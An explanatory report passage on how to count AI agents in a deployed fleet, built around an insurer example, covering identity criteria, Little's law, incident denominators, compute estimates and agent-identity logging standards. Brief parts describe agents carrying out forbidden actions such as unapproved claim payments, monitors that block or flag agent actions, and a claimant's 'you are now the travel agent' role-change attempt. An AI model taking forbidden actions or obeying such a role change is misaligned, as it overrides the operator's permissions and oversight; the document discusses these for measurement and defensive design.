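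Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation rather than in any model. They argue that it emerges as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, so it can survive a change of replica or even of model. They contrast this with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. Those characters also seem to have desires, but the two players' minds explain everything in the game, so there is no need to suppose that there are four minds. In a conversation with a language model, they argue, nobody can predict the exchange efficiently without attributing mental states to the character. Their case depends on the view that something has a mind if attributing mental states to it yields this kind of predictive success. It also concerns conversations with human users, so it is unclear how it applies to the insurer's subagents, which receive their tasks from another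 instance.

A recognisable character is a poor guide to how many agents there are. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, observes that users may recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model or conversation produced it. The same character can appear in a fresh conversation, in another model that imitates it or in a human parody, and a conversation can continue after its familiar character has gone. Loi compares this to a guitarist's style, which listeners can recognise in a solo that someone else plays. If every motor claimant says she dealt with the same friendly agent, the insurer learns about the agents' manner but not how many there are.

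Asking the agents doesn't help much either, because what they say about themselves depends on how the request is worded. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, treat an agent as a lasting combination of identity, memory and permitted actions that an operator can attach to different models and machines. They installed 16 invented identities in each of three model configurations. In all 48 cases, the agent could name its "direct parent", the identity before it in its lineage, when asked for that fact alone. When asked to describe itself and where it came from, it named the parent in only one case. The prompt for the self-description didn't mention parents, so the omission doesn't show that the identity had failed. Zhao and Zhao did not move an agent from one model to another during its life, so their results don't show whether an identity of this kind survives the move.

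### Five events in the insurer's fleet

The table below applies each candidate to five events that could happen at the insurer. The candidates agree on some events and disagree on others. The table leaves out subagents and assumes that every session stays in the assistant persona. The growth column shows how many individuals exist at one moment before the growth and at one moment after it. The other columns show how many individuals take part in one piece of work from start to end. A number in brackets comes from a stricter or looser reading of the same candidate.

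| Candidate | Growth from 20 to 200 sessions | Move to another replica | Change of model | Copy of a session | Summary in place of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 → 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Physical instance (here, a replica) | 2 → 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Virtual instance | 20 → 200 | 1 (2) | 2 | 2 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Thread | 20 → 200 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 (2) |
| Persona within an instance | 20 → 200 | 1 (2) | 2 | 2 (3) | 2 (1) |
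| Persona across a model | 1 → 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward pass | Ten times as many per minute | Thousands | Thousands | Thousands | Thousands |

When the insurer gets busy, there is still one model and one persona across it. Virtual instances and threads increase with the number of sessions. Replicas increase too, but their number depends on the autoscaler's target of ten sessions each. With a target of twenty, the same midday work would take ten replicas. Forward passes are too numerous to be a useful count here, since the model makes one for every token it processes.

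**Move to another replica.** When the new replica rebuilds the cache, Beckmann and Butlin say there may be one virtual instance, whose internal states the new replica reconstructs, or two, the second of which begins by repeating the first one's history. They find the one-instance reading plausible because the reconstruction is so close to the original. An operator also has a practical reason to count one instance, because otherwise the number of agents would depend on whether the serving software copied the cache or recomputed it, which makes almost no difference to what the agent does next.

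Suppose that an insurer's usual model passes a difficult claim to a larger one. There is still one thread, because the claimant sees one conversation and the promise of a hire car is still in its text. But there are now two virtual instances, one for each model. The second model may weigh the same evidence differently, and tests of the first are a poor guide to how the second will behave. An engineer who wants to know why the later decision was wrong has to examine both instances.

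**Copy of a session.** When two of the insurer's customers collide, the software uses one session to establish what happened, then copies it with its full context so that a separate copy can deal with each driver. "Continues the same context as" then fails to sort the work into groups, much as "has shared a replica with" did, because each copy continues the original but neither continues the other.

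Lewis's account of a dividing person fits this case well and gives two threads that share their first part. For virtual instances, the insurer needs a rule for whether the original continues after the split. The count is two if the original continues as one of the copies, and three if it ends and two new instances begin. Nothing in the computation identifies either copy as the original, but the software can mark one as the continuation when it makes the split. Under both rules, each copy inherits any promise the original made.

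Replacing an agent's context with a summary is a larger break than moving the agent between replicas, because the new cache is computed from the summary and the old cache cannot be rebuilt from it. If the summary leaves out the hire car, the agent that continues has no trace of the promise. By the criterion of shared internal results, the replacement starts a second virtual instance, even though the model is the same. Someone who defines a virtual instance by the conversation alone would still count one.

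The thread continues if a summary counts as taking over the context. Counting it that way is reasonable when the summary includes the open questions and commitments, but doubtful when it is a single line. At the earlier rate of one summary for every ten claims, the insurer's day contains 3,840 threads and 4,224 virtual instances.

### Arbitrary, or relative to a purpose?

Some philosophers deny that one of these candidates has to be right. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Shanahan (2025) similarly suggests in *Palatable conceptions of disembodied being* that a language model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

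Writers on AI safety have compared AI systems to Pando, an aspen clone in Utah. Pando looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees, but they are genetically identical and grow from one root system. A forester and a plant pathologist can agree on every fact about the trees and still sensibly count them differently. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so the forester can count 47,000. The pathologist can count one, because their shared genes leave all the trees vulnerable to the same diseases.

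Similarly, the insurer's sessions can fail separately or together. One session may receive a forged invoice that the others don't receive, while a flaw in the weights may make all 200 misread genuine invoices. The comparison with Pando is imperfect because the trunks share one living root system, whereas each replica holds its own copy of the weights. But it does show that "one or many?" can have two correct answers even when all the facts are known.

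Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, calls the search for the physical "what" behind a conversation reasonably interesting but ultimately a dead end. That may be true if the aim is a single answer for every purpose. But that wouldn't make the count arbitrary, because most purposes rule out most levels. The insurer has to count models to find out how many sets of weights to test, and replicas to plan for a power failure. To find out who promised the hire car, it has to follow the thread, since the promise passes on with the context. Once two people agree on the purpose and the criterion, they should get the same number from the same records.

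This defence works less well for moral questions. If some AI systems can suffer, the number of sufferers presumably does not depend on why someone wants to know. Birch's candidates and Register's requirement of coherent values are attempts to identify what would be suffering, and an operator cannot replace that with whichever unit is convenient. Beckmann and Butlin allow that language models might host several kinds of mind at once. There could then be several correct totals, but each would still be a fact about the system rather than a choice made by whoever is counting.

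Even for ordinary management, the purpose of a count can leave some cases undecided. To sample its agents' work, the insurer could either treat a summary as the start of a new agent or not. Either rule would work, but the insurer has to write one down before it counts and keep to it. Otherwise, its daily total could rise from 3,840 to 4,224 because someone changed the rule, even though the fleet did the same work.

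## Measuring a number that rises and falls with load

Suppose the insurer counts each session's main instance as one agent, even if it changes replica or its context is summarized, and counts subagents separately. An honest report on a single day could still give 20, 80, 200 or 3,840 agents, because the insurer hasn't yet decided how to treat time.

### Six measures of one day

Let N(t) be the number of agents running at time t. At the insurer, N(t) is 20 for sixteen hours of the day and 200 for the other eight, apart from a short rise and a short fall between the two levels. The table gives six ways to turn this curve, or the list of agent start and end times behind it, into a number.

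| Measure | Definition | The insurer's day | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | N(t) at one chosen moment | 20 at 3 a.m., 200 at noon | How many agents are running now? |
| Peak | The highest value of N(t) in the period | 200 | How many agents ever run at once? |
| Time-average | Agent-hours divided by the hours in the period | 80 | How big is the fleet over the whole period? |
| Number started | Agents whose run begins in the period | 3,840 | How many new pieces of work began? |
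| Number distinct | Agents that ran at any point in the period, each counted once | About 3,860 | How many agents could have done something that happened in the period? |
| Agent-hours | The running times of all agents in the period, added up | 1,920 | For how long were agents in a position to act? |

The agent-hours come from 3,840 sessions of half an hour each, and dividing 1,920 by 24 gives the average of 80.

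A snapshot of the number of running agents depends on who takes it and when. A night manager who checks the dashboard at 3 a.m. could correctly report 20 agents for years, even if many more run during the day.

The measured peak depends on the interval over which sessions are averaged. The figure of 200 assumes that claims arrive evenly. If claimants write independently, the number of open sessions at midday varies around 200 with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200), so the day's highest value would probably be above 220. A chart of hourly averages wouldn't show this. Adding the peaks of separate roles also doesn't give the fleet's peak. If travel claims peaked in the evening and motor claims at noon, the sum would be higher than the fleet's actual peak.

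The time-average has the opposite fault, because it understates the load at midday. The number of open sessions is 80 only briefly, as it rises to 200 or falls back to 20. Anyone who prepares for 80 agents will have to handle 200 at midday.

At the insurer, the number of agents started each day and the number of distinct agents running that day differ only by the 20 or so sessions that cross midnight. But in a fleet of 50 agents that each run for a month, no agents would start on most days, while the daily count of distinct agents would stay at 50. Adding up thirty of those daily counts would give 1,500.

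Agent-hours don't show how the number of running agents varied, since 1,920 agent-hours could be 80 agents running all day or 1,920 agents running for one hour. They are also a poor measure of effort because they include time spent waiting. In Microsoft's research agent, the model was computing for less than 6% of a session.

All these figures leave out subagents. The insurer's 7,680 subagents run for three minutes each, which adds 384 agent-hours. With them, the day has 2,304 agent-hours, an average of 96 instances and a peak of 240.

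### Little's law

Three of these measures are linked by a result from the theory of queues, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961:

average number present = arrival rate × average stay, or L = λW

This formula gives the insurer's 20 open sessions at 40 claims an hour (40 × 0.5 hours) and 200 at 400 claims an hour (400 × 0.5 hours). Over the whole day, claims average 160 an hour, so the average number of open sessions is 80 (160 × 0.5 hours).

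The law holds because the total agent-hours in a day are the same whether we add them up moment by moment or session by session. The first total is the average number of agents present times the length of the day, and the second is the number of sessions times their average length. Both equal 1,920 agent-hours, and dividing them by 24 hours gives the formula.

This argument requires all three quantities to cover the same set of sessions, but claims can arrive unevenly and sessions can vary in length. If claims wait in a queue before a session opens, the insurer has to either leave the waiting time out of the stay or include the waiting claims in the number present. The period must also be long compared with a session, so that sessions cut off at its start or end have little effect on the result. Sessions also have to end. If the software failed to close one session in a hundred, about 38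 unclosed sessions would accumulate each day. After a week, the dashboard would show almost 470 open sessions at midday, instead of the 200 implied by the claims and the real length of their sessions.

The average stay must be calculated over all sessions that start, not just those open at a given moment. Suppose half the sessions last 10 minutes and half last 50, for an average of 30. At any moment, five long sessions are open for every short one, because each long one stays open five times as long. An engineer who averaged the lengths of the sessions open at noon would get about 43 minutes. With that average, the formula would give 289 sessions instead of 200.

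Little's law describes averages, so its result can be wrong just after the load changes suddenly. Suppose claims go from 40 to 400 an hour at nine o'clock and every session lasts exactly 30 minutes. At 9:15, the open sessions are the 10 that started between 8:45 and 9:00 and the 100 that started since. That makes 110, while the formula gives 20 with the old rate and 200 with the new one. The number reaches 200 only at 9:30. When the rate drops in the afternoon, the same lag leaves more sessions open for half an hour than the formula gives with the lower rate, and the two errors cancel over the day.

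A shorter burst shows the problem more clearly. If a hailstorm brings 300 extra claims in five minutes during an otherwise quiet hour, 340 claims arrive that hour and the formula gives an average of 170 open sessions. That is about right for the whole hour, but about 320 sessions are open just after the burst.

The law also converts the number of instances started over a period into the average number running at once, if their average lifetime is known. Nixon and colleagues' 875,921 serving instances in a year amount to about 100 starts an hour, but the average lifetime is missing. About 1,000 instances were running at a time if that average was ten hours, and about 100 if it was one hour.

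### Shorter sessions, fewer agents, the same work

If the insurer's sessions took 15 minutes instead of 30, 10 would be open in the quiet hours and 100 in the busy ones. The average would fall to 40 and the day's total to 960 agent-hours. The fleet would still settle 3,840 claims, but someone who followed only the number of agents running would conclude that the insurer had cut its fleet in half.

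Session lengths do change quickly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest-running sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The average session may have changed much less, but if all sessions had lengthened in that proportion, the number running at once would have nearly doubled without users starting any more tasks.

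Short runs cause a different problem for anyone who counts at intervals. If the insurer records what is running at the start of every hour, it has a 1 in 20 chance of catching a three-minute subagent. Over 24 hourly snapshots, it would therefore record about 384 of the day's 7,680 subagents, or 5%, and half of the main instances. Subagents would make up a sixth of the instances it recorded, although they account for two thirds of the runs.

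The snapshots still give the right average. 384 sightings over 24 snapshots is an average of 16 subagents at a time, which matches the result from Little's law. This works as long as subagents don't start on a schedule. If a nightly job launched a batch at one minute past each hour, the snapshots would miss every one of them.

### Twelve forbidden actions

Suppose the insurer's agents carry out 12 forbidden actions in one day, such as paying a claim without approval. All 12 occur in four sessions, which share the same role. How often do the insurer's agents misbehave?

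| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 4 of 3,840 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 960 |
| Runs, with subagents | 4 of 11,520, if only main instances were at fault | 1 in 2,880 |
| Roles | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Agent-hours | 12 in 1,920 | 6.25 actions per 1,000 agent-hours |

A claimant would care about the rate per session because it is the chance that her claim is affected. The rate per role shows how many managers have something to investigate. The rate per agent-hour helps predict the number of incidents in the next shift. If incidents are proportional to running time, an hour at midday, with its 200 agent-hours, should bring 1.25 forbidden actions, and an hour at night should bring 0.125.

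Each rate can change even when the agents behave the same way. If sessions took half as long and the same 12 actions occurred, the rate per agent-hour would double to 12.5 per 1,000, while the rate per session would stay at 1 in 960. If each orchestrator started ten subagents instead of two, the day would have 42,240 runs and the rate per run would fall to 1 in 10,560. An operator could therefore make the rate per run look better by splitting the same work among more subagents.

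A rate for the whole fleet also understates a problem confined to one role. If the four sessions all handled motor claims, the rate for that role was 1 in 480 sessions, and if they all handled travel claims, it was 1 in 192.

Dividing the incidents from a whole period by the average number of agents is wrong. "4 of our 80 agents misbehaved" gives a rate of 5%, but it compares sessions from a whole day with the sessions open at one moment. After twenty such days, 80 sessions would have misbehaved and the same calculation would give 100%. Incidents that accumulate over a period need a denominator that accumulates too, such as sessions started or agent-hours.

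The numerator needs as much care. Twelve actions by four sessions should not be counted as twelve independent failures, because one session may have repeated the same forbidden payment nine times after a single misunderstanding. Treating them as independent will understate the uncertainty, so the insurer should publish both the number of actions and the number of sessions.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

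In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its own agents to build new models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same number for the "main internal platform". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports over 30,000 agents "at the company". Leaving out the platform widens the scope to the whole company, but a count from one platform is only a minimum for a company that uses several.

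None of the three articles explains what Anthropic counted as one agent. An agent could be a session, with or without its subagents, and the count may or may not include sessions waiting for a researcher to answer. "At any one time" suggests an average over time, but a typical snapshot or an average over working hours would also fit the phrase.

If 30,000 is a time-average and the platform has the same daily pattern as the insurer, the number of agents running at once swings between 7,500 and 75,000. The swing is smaller if research agents work through the night, as they may well do. We also can't tell from the figure alone how many agents Anthropic starts. By Little's law, an average of 30,000 running agents means 1.44 million starts a day if the average run lasts half an hour, and 90,000 if it lasts eight hours.

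Anthropic also published an incident rate per decision. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That makes at least 21,000 blocked decisions. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, and if 30,000 is an average over the whole month, the agents ran for about 22 million agent-hours. Each agent then made about 45 decisions an hour, and the monitor blocked roughly one decision per 1,000 agent-hours, or one every two minutes across the platform. This sounds far more frequent than one in 47,000, although both rates describe the same month.

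Comparing this figure with the insurer's 6.25 per 1,000 agent-hours does not show that Anthropic's agents behave better, because the insurer's figure covers actions that agents carried out and Anthropic's covers actions that a monitor stopped. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the monitor may have let harmful ones through.

A second monitor reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. The total number of transcripts is missing, so the share that is flagged can't be calculated.

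### How many agents the chips could run

Much larger numbers come from dividing computing power by what one agent needs. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post about the likely number of the first human-level AI systems, reduces the method to one line:

population = available computing power ÷ computing power per system

The result depends heavily on the divisor. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two divisors. The first is the computing power of a human brain. If OpenAI can perform 10²⁵ operations a day and matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ a second, the answer is around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own method gives about 500 times as many from the same computing power.

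Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of memory chips, which limits how many AI processors manufacturers can build. They convert projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 processors, then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a leading model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 to 171 million agents at a time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same method gives about 1.9 billion.

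Li and Bye also compare the agents with employees, using agent-hours. Running without a break, the leading models' agents would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. Each agent counts as 4.2 workers because a week has 168 hours and a full-time worker works about 40 of them. The comparison holds only if the agents have work to do at every hour of the week.

That condition separates capacity from a headcount. The insurer's twenty replicas could hold 200 sessions around the clock, or 4,800 agent-hours a day, but it uses only 1,920 (40%). Its autoscaler shuts most of the replicas down at night. An estimate based on its hardware would give 200 agents at an hour when only 20 agents are running.

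Worldwide, there are more reasons for a gap. Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could leave chips unused, and that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents. Companies also need chips to train models. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. If so, and if customers used their share as unevenly as the insurer does, the low estimate of 33 million agents would fall to an average of 2.6 million.

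Capacity can also grow faster than the hardware's peak computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. The calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the underlying index. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. A capacity estimate can therefore be off by a factor of two, even if there is enough work to keep all the agents busy.

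### An hour of a fast agent

The same hardware can run a few fast agents or many slow ones, so the number of agents a chip can run also depends on how fast each one has to be. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the time for a processing step as the time taken by the arithmetic or by moving data from memory, whichever is longer. A replica has to read the model's weights from memory at each step however many sessions it serves, so while that reading takes longest, an extra session adds little time. Once the arithmetic or reading the sessions' own caches takes longer, every extra session slows down the others.

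Tests of serving hardware report a system's total output together with the speed of each request. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* plots one against the other at several levels of concurrency. The test's main result is the number of simultaneous agents the system can support per megawatt while meeting targets for minimum speed and maximum delay. The same chips could score higher if the targets were less strict.

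Systems running the same number of agents can also complete different amounts of work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a test in which a fixed number of simulated agents send requests, and a faster system completes more of them in the same time. By Little's law, 100 agents that each send a new request as soon as the last one finishes will complete 12,000 requests an hour if each request takes 30 seconds, and 24,000 if each takes 15. In both cases, the agents use 100 agent-hours during that hour.

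A faster model would shorten the insurer's sessions less, because they include time spent waiting for claimants. If 20 of a session's 30 minutes are waiting, a model that worked twice as fast would shorten the session to 25 minutes, and an agent-hour would cover 2.4 claims instead of 2. A subagent that never waits would finish in half the time. The insurer can make its agent-hours comparable from year to year by also publishing the number of claims settled per agent-hour.

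Forecasts sometimes state speed explicitly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That equals 50 million copies at human speed in hours of human thought, but the two groups would be good at different things. A long chain of reasoning where each step depends on the last would take a fast copy a week and a slow copy almost a year, and adding more slow copies wouldn't shorten it. Supervision would differ too, because someone who watched one fast copy for an hour would have fifty hours' worth of thought to check.

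Counting tokens instead of hours accounts for the higher output of a fast agent, but most of an agent's tokens are repeats. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, traffic that OpenRouter classified as agents' used 7.3 trillion tokens, and traffic it classified as human used 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts.

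Each call resends the whole history, so a session of ten calls that each add 1,000 tokens sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new. A session of twenty such calls sends 210,000, almost four times as many. If an insurer measured its fleet in tokens, the fleet would therefore appear to grow whenever claims took more calls to settle, even with the same number of agents at work.

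## Keeping records from which agents can be counted

The insurer needs to know when each run started and ended to calculate agent-hours, and which role each run worked for to calculate incidents per role. Its software has to record these facts at the time, because a three-minute subagent leaves behind only its findings and whatever the software logged. An investigator would struggle to work out later, from timing alone, which session started a subagent, because at midday about 200 sessions are open and together they start about 13 subagents a minute.

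### What to record during a run

| Field | What it holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights that produced the replies | Nobody can tell which sessions a faulty version handled |
| Configuration version | The prompt, tools and settings in force | A later edit overwrites the prompt that caused an error |
| Role | Motor, home or travel | Incidents have no manager and no denominator by role |
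| Session | The piece of work that the run belongs to | Requests from ten sessions on one replica run together |
| Parent session | The session that started this run, if any | Subagents look like independent agents |
| Responsible human | The manager on that day | Today's staff list names a successor |
| Start and end | Two times | Nobody can work out concurrency or agent-hours |
| Reason for ending | Completed, crashed, timed out, handed over or stopped | A retry looks like a second claim |

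Each field needs its own identifier. If the insurer combined the fields into one name, such as "motor-v3-Jones", a change of manager would look like a new agent.

Each run also needs its own identifier, because the insurer can combine records later but cannot split them. If every run is linked to its session and role, the insurer can group 11,520 runs into 3,840 sessions or three roles. If it logs only the role, it cannot recover the sessions.

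Most of the record should exist before the agent does anything, since an agent that crashes can't report how it was set up. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates database faults and writes a file called an "envelope" once, at the start. The envelope holds the agent's version and its delegation chain, which shows whose authority it acts under. Because the agent writes its own files, three separate programs capture what it does, and another compares their records with the agent's afterwards. For counting, it is safer still if the software that starts a run issues the run's identifier, so that no agent has to name itself.

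When one agent passes a task to another, the record has to connect the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample entry with separate identifiers for the whole workflow, the task and the task that called it. The entry also includes both agents' identities, the permissions used, the outcome and the duration.

### What gets one identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for identifying each running AI system. The paper models its IDs on aircraft tail numbers, each of which belongs to one plane and can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. An ID consists of an identifier and attributes, such as past incidents or safety certificates. The identifier refers to an instance, which the paper defines by a user and a history of interaction. One person's chat session is one instance. If that person asks the system to regenerate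 a reply, a new instance begins, because the two versions of the conversation can develop differently.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues also suggest linking an instance's ID to those of its "ancestors", the instances that created it or whose context it inherited. They note that with these links, the exact boundary between instances matters less, because the same information can be reached wherever the boundary is drawn. In their later paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues explain that existing access tokens can't replace such IDs because a token works for only one service. It can't connect an agent's activity across services or connect subagents to the agent that started them.

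Engineers already issue identifiers to running software. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identities of a model, an agent (a model configured with a prompt and tools) and a workload (one running process or container). Under SPIFFE, a framework for workload identity, an authority checks the properties of a process and then issues it a short-lived credential. One agent configuration can run as thousands of workloads, each with its own credential. But ten of the insurer's sessions might share one process, and so one credential. If credentials expired after ten minutes, a half-hour session would use at least three. The number of credentials is therefore a poor guide to the number of agents.

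OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises what software reports about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide separate fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation. They also provide separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that produced the reply, which helps when a router switches models. But software must always supply only the type of operation and the model's provider. Most of the other fields are required only when the information is available or applicable, so a log can follow the conventions and still lack the information needed to count agents. The conventions still have the status "Development".

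Company directories, which list who may use which systems, record agents at a higher level. Microsoft recommends one identity in its Entra directory for each "logical agent". In Microsoft's example, a retailer has three agents, for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. They run in the same environment, so they share one template, called a blueprint, but each has its own identity and permissions. The insurer could set up its three roles the same way. Microsoft also requires each identity to have a human sponsor from the moment it is created.

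The number of identities would stay at three at midday. Microsoft advises against separate identities for replicas, meetings or documents, and recommends session identifiers within the application instead. Its use of "instance" can be confusing, though. One page recommends "a unique identity per agent instance", where "instance" seems to mean a separately deployed agent, as in Microsoft's example of five sales teams that each deploy the same sales assistant. In the advice on replicas, which says that many instances can share an identity, "instance" means a running copy of the code.

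The directory allows temporary identities that an orchestrator creates for one task and then deletes, but Microsoft limits some outside management platforms to 250 identities per blueprint. If the insurer used such a platform and gave every run an identity, its 200 main instances and 40 subagents at midday would just fit, but an ordinary random peak would exceed the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether each instance should have its own identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for this because otherwise nobody can attribute an action to one of several identical subagents. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), which is about identities visible to other parties on a network, warns that identifying short-lived instances could create needless complexity and privacy problems. It proposes separating the logical agent from its "current runtime presence". The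 insurer can address both concerns by showing a repair firm only the motor role's lasting identifier and keeping the identifiers of individual runs in its own log.

Standards bodies have not settled how to identify agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ask whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to bind an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate possible solutions.

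Existing standards are weakest where one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, a common standard for granting programs access, handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of steps. *AIP* (2026) finds that Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents from different organisations cooperate, lets agents declare their own identities without proof and has no mechanism for recording delegations for audit. If an insurer's agent uses the protocol to send a task to a repair firm's agent, the insurer therefore has to log the delegation itself.

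### One changed word

Two commercial products show how much the choice of identifier affects a count. Grafana's *Use the agent catalog* describes a monitoring tool that lists agents by name and version. By default, the version is a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), so in practice any change to the prompt produces a new version. Flowable's *Agent Instances* describes software for managing business processes that records each running or completed execution of an agent as one "agent instance".

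The insurer has five system prompts, one for each role and one for each of its two kinds of subagent. Suppose that at noon someone changes "You should ask for photographs" to "You must ask for photographs" in the motor prompt. Grafana's catalogue would show six versions for the day instead of five. Flowable's list would still have 11,520 entries, provided that the insurer had defined its subagents as agents too. If each orchestrator started more subagents, Flowable's list would grow and Grafana's catalogue would stay the same.

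The hash can also be misleading in less obvious ways. If the insurer's software wrote the claim number into the system prompt, each of the day's 3,840 sessions would appear as a new version. Operators can avoid this by declaring a version themselves, which then replaces the hash. Giving the motor agent a tool that approves payments would not create a new version, although Grafana records the change of tools.

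*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a way to detect such mismatches. An organisation declares a rule for when two records refer to the same thing, but its software in effect applies its own. Each rule sorts the records into groups. An auditor looks for a pair of records that the declared rule groups together and the software separates. One such pair proves that the rules differ. If the insurer has declared that the motor configuration stays the same until its duties change, a session from just before noon and one from just after are such a pair. Ordinary checks would miss this because every record is correct and no two records contradict each other.

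Case's test checks for errors in only one direction. A mechanism does not fail it for merging things that the declared rule separates, but merging matters just as much for a count because it makes the total too low.

The table shows how many identifiers each scheme would produce for the insurer's day, before any change to a prompt.

| Scheme | What gets one identifier | Insurer's day |
|---|---|---|
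| Chan, Kolt and colleagues' IDs | An instance | 11,520 |
| SPIFFE | A running process | Depends on how sessions share processes |
| OpenTelemetry's conversation field | A conversation | 3,840, if subagents share their session's identifier |
| Microsoft's directory | A logical agent | 3, or 5 with the two kinds of subagent |
| Grafana's catalogue | A name and version | 5 |
| Flowable's list | An execution | 11,520 |

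### When to keep, replace or branch an identifier

Software that issues identifiers needs a rule for every event that could interrupt or divide a session. It can keep the identifier, replace it (close it and open a new one that links back to it), or branch (open a new linked identifier while the original stays open). The rules below suit the insurer, which treats a session as continuing when its context is summarised.

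| Event | Session identifier | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the context intact | Keep | New workload credential |
| Crash, then retry from the beginning | Replace | "Crashed" for the old session, "retry of" for the new one |
| Copy | Branch | Link from the copy to the original |
| Merge | Branch from both | Links to both originals, which stay open until they stop |
| Summary in place of the context | Keep | Time of the summary |
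| Changed prompt | Keep | New configuration version |
| Changed model | Keep | New model version and time of the switch |
| Changed permissions | Keep | New configuration version and new credential |
| Handover to another role | Replace | New role and responsible human |
| Handover to another manager | Keep | New responsible human and time of the change |

The insurer can keep the session identifier without assuming that the same agent continues after a summary. If the log shows when each summary occurred, anyone who thinks a summary starts a new virtual instance can still count that way.

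Records need to link copied and merged instances to the instances they came from, because mistakes carry over. If a session accepts a forged police report and the software then copies the session to deal with two drivers, both copies contain the forgery. Chan, Kolt and colleagues treat each branch as a separate instance. They also treat a merged instance as new, because the instances that went into it could continue separately.

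When an agent's model or permissions change, the organisation needs to log the change and recheck the agent's credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that material changes to a model, such as further training, trigger "re-attestation", a fresh check of what the agent's credentials claim about it. If an agent keeps running after the user session that authorised it ends, the organisation also needs a policy on whether its credentials expire, transfer or require new authorisation.

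Only an authorised change should produce a new configuration version. Zhao and Zhao build this rule into their agents' identities, which an untrusted request must not alter. If a claimant writes "you are now the travel agent", no identifier should change.

### Ten log lines, five totals

The log below covers part of an invented morning at the insurer. Someone edits the motor prompt at 09:18, so session 8 uses version M2 while session 1 finishes on M1. P1 and I1 are the prompts of the subagents that check policies and invoices. To save space, the log leaves out the model version, which is the same throughout, and the manager, who is the same for every session of a given role.

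| Run | Link | Role | Prompt | Start | End | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Motor | M1 | 09:00 | 09:30 | Completed |
| 2 | Subagent of 1 | None | P1 | 09:05 | 09:08 | Completed |
| 3 | Subagent of 1 | None | I1 | 09:05 | 09:08 | Completed |
| 4 | None | Home | H1 | 09:10 | 09:14 | Crashed |
| 5 | Retry of 4 | Home | H1 | 09:15 | 09:45 | Completed |
| 6 | Subagent of 5 | None | P1 | 09:20 | 09:23 | Completed |
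| 7 | Subagent of 5 | None | I1 | 09:20 | 09:23 | Completed |
| 8 | None | Motor | M2 | 09:21 | 09:51 | Completed |
| 9 | Subagent of 8 | None | P1 | 09:26 | 09:29 | Completed |
| 10 | Subagent of 8 | None | I1 | 09:26 | 09:29 | Completed |

At least five totals follow from these lines.

| What one counts | How to find it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Roles at work | List the different roles | 2 (motor, home) |
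| Claims | Count sessions, joining each retry to its original | 3 (run 1, runs 4 and 5, run 8) |
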